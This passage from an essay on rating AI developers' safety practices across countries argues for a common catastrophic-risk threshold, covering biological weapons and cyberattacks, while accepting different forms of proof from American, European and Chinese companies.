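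Extra points would also reward secrecy, since companies in the most secretive country would get the largest bonus. Every company in a country would get the same bonus, despite the large differences that Arena found between Chinese developers' models. The Future of Life Institute rejects this kind of adjustment. It briefs its experts on Chinese rules, but its grading scales set absolute standards meant to apply regardless of a company's size or location.

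Raters can answer the objection by keeping the threshold for severe risks the same everywhere and varying only the proof they accept. Suppose the standard requires that someone competent test, before release, whether the model gives a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon. If it does, the company must add safeguards or delay the release. A developer that skipped the test would fail wherever it was based. An American developer could prove it met the standard with a system card and its testers' reports, a European one with confirmation from the AI Office, and a Chinese one with a certificate from a domestic auditor that names the risk and the model.

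This approach requires a standard that isn't merely a Western preference. Zhang and colleagues, who work at Chinese, American and British universities, provide some evidence that one exists. China's AI Safety Governance Framework and the frameworks of leading American developers both cover biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The researchers count an event as a catastrophe if it causes at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage. They describe this threshold as consistent with both California's SB 53 and the most severe level in China's disaster relief plan.

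A 2025 framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable risks, such as making harmful biological agents easier to acquire. It also recommends benchmarks for testing. Zhang and colleagues want Chinese regulators to require evaluations of catastrophic risks. A rater who marks down a Chinese developer for skipping such an evaluation therefore applies a standard that has support within China.

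Agreeing on which risks matter doesn't settle how much risk is too much. China's governance framework is voluntary, and Zhang and colleagues cite research finding that Chinese laboratories acknowledge dangerous-capability testing but haven't systematically adopted it. American companies' thresholds also differ from one another and change over time. A rater would have to choose a threshold, publish it and defend it.

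A single threshold would be wrong for some other subjects, such as which jokes are offensive or how a chatbot should discuss religion, because people in different countries reasonably disagree about them. A rater could leave these subjects out of an international score, or report them separately, without relaxing the standard for biological weapons.

The approach still disadvantages a careful company in a country with no credible auditor or regulator, because the company can't prove what it does and its range stays wide. Buyers have good reason to be cautious about such a company, but a rater should make clear that evidence is missing, not that the company failed. The company can sometimes help fill the gap by commissioning an assessment, as DeepSeek did from Concordia AI.
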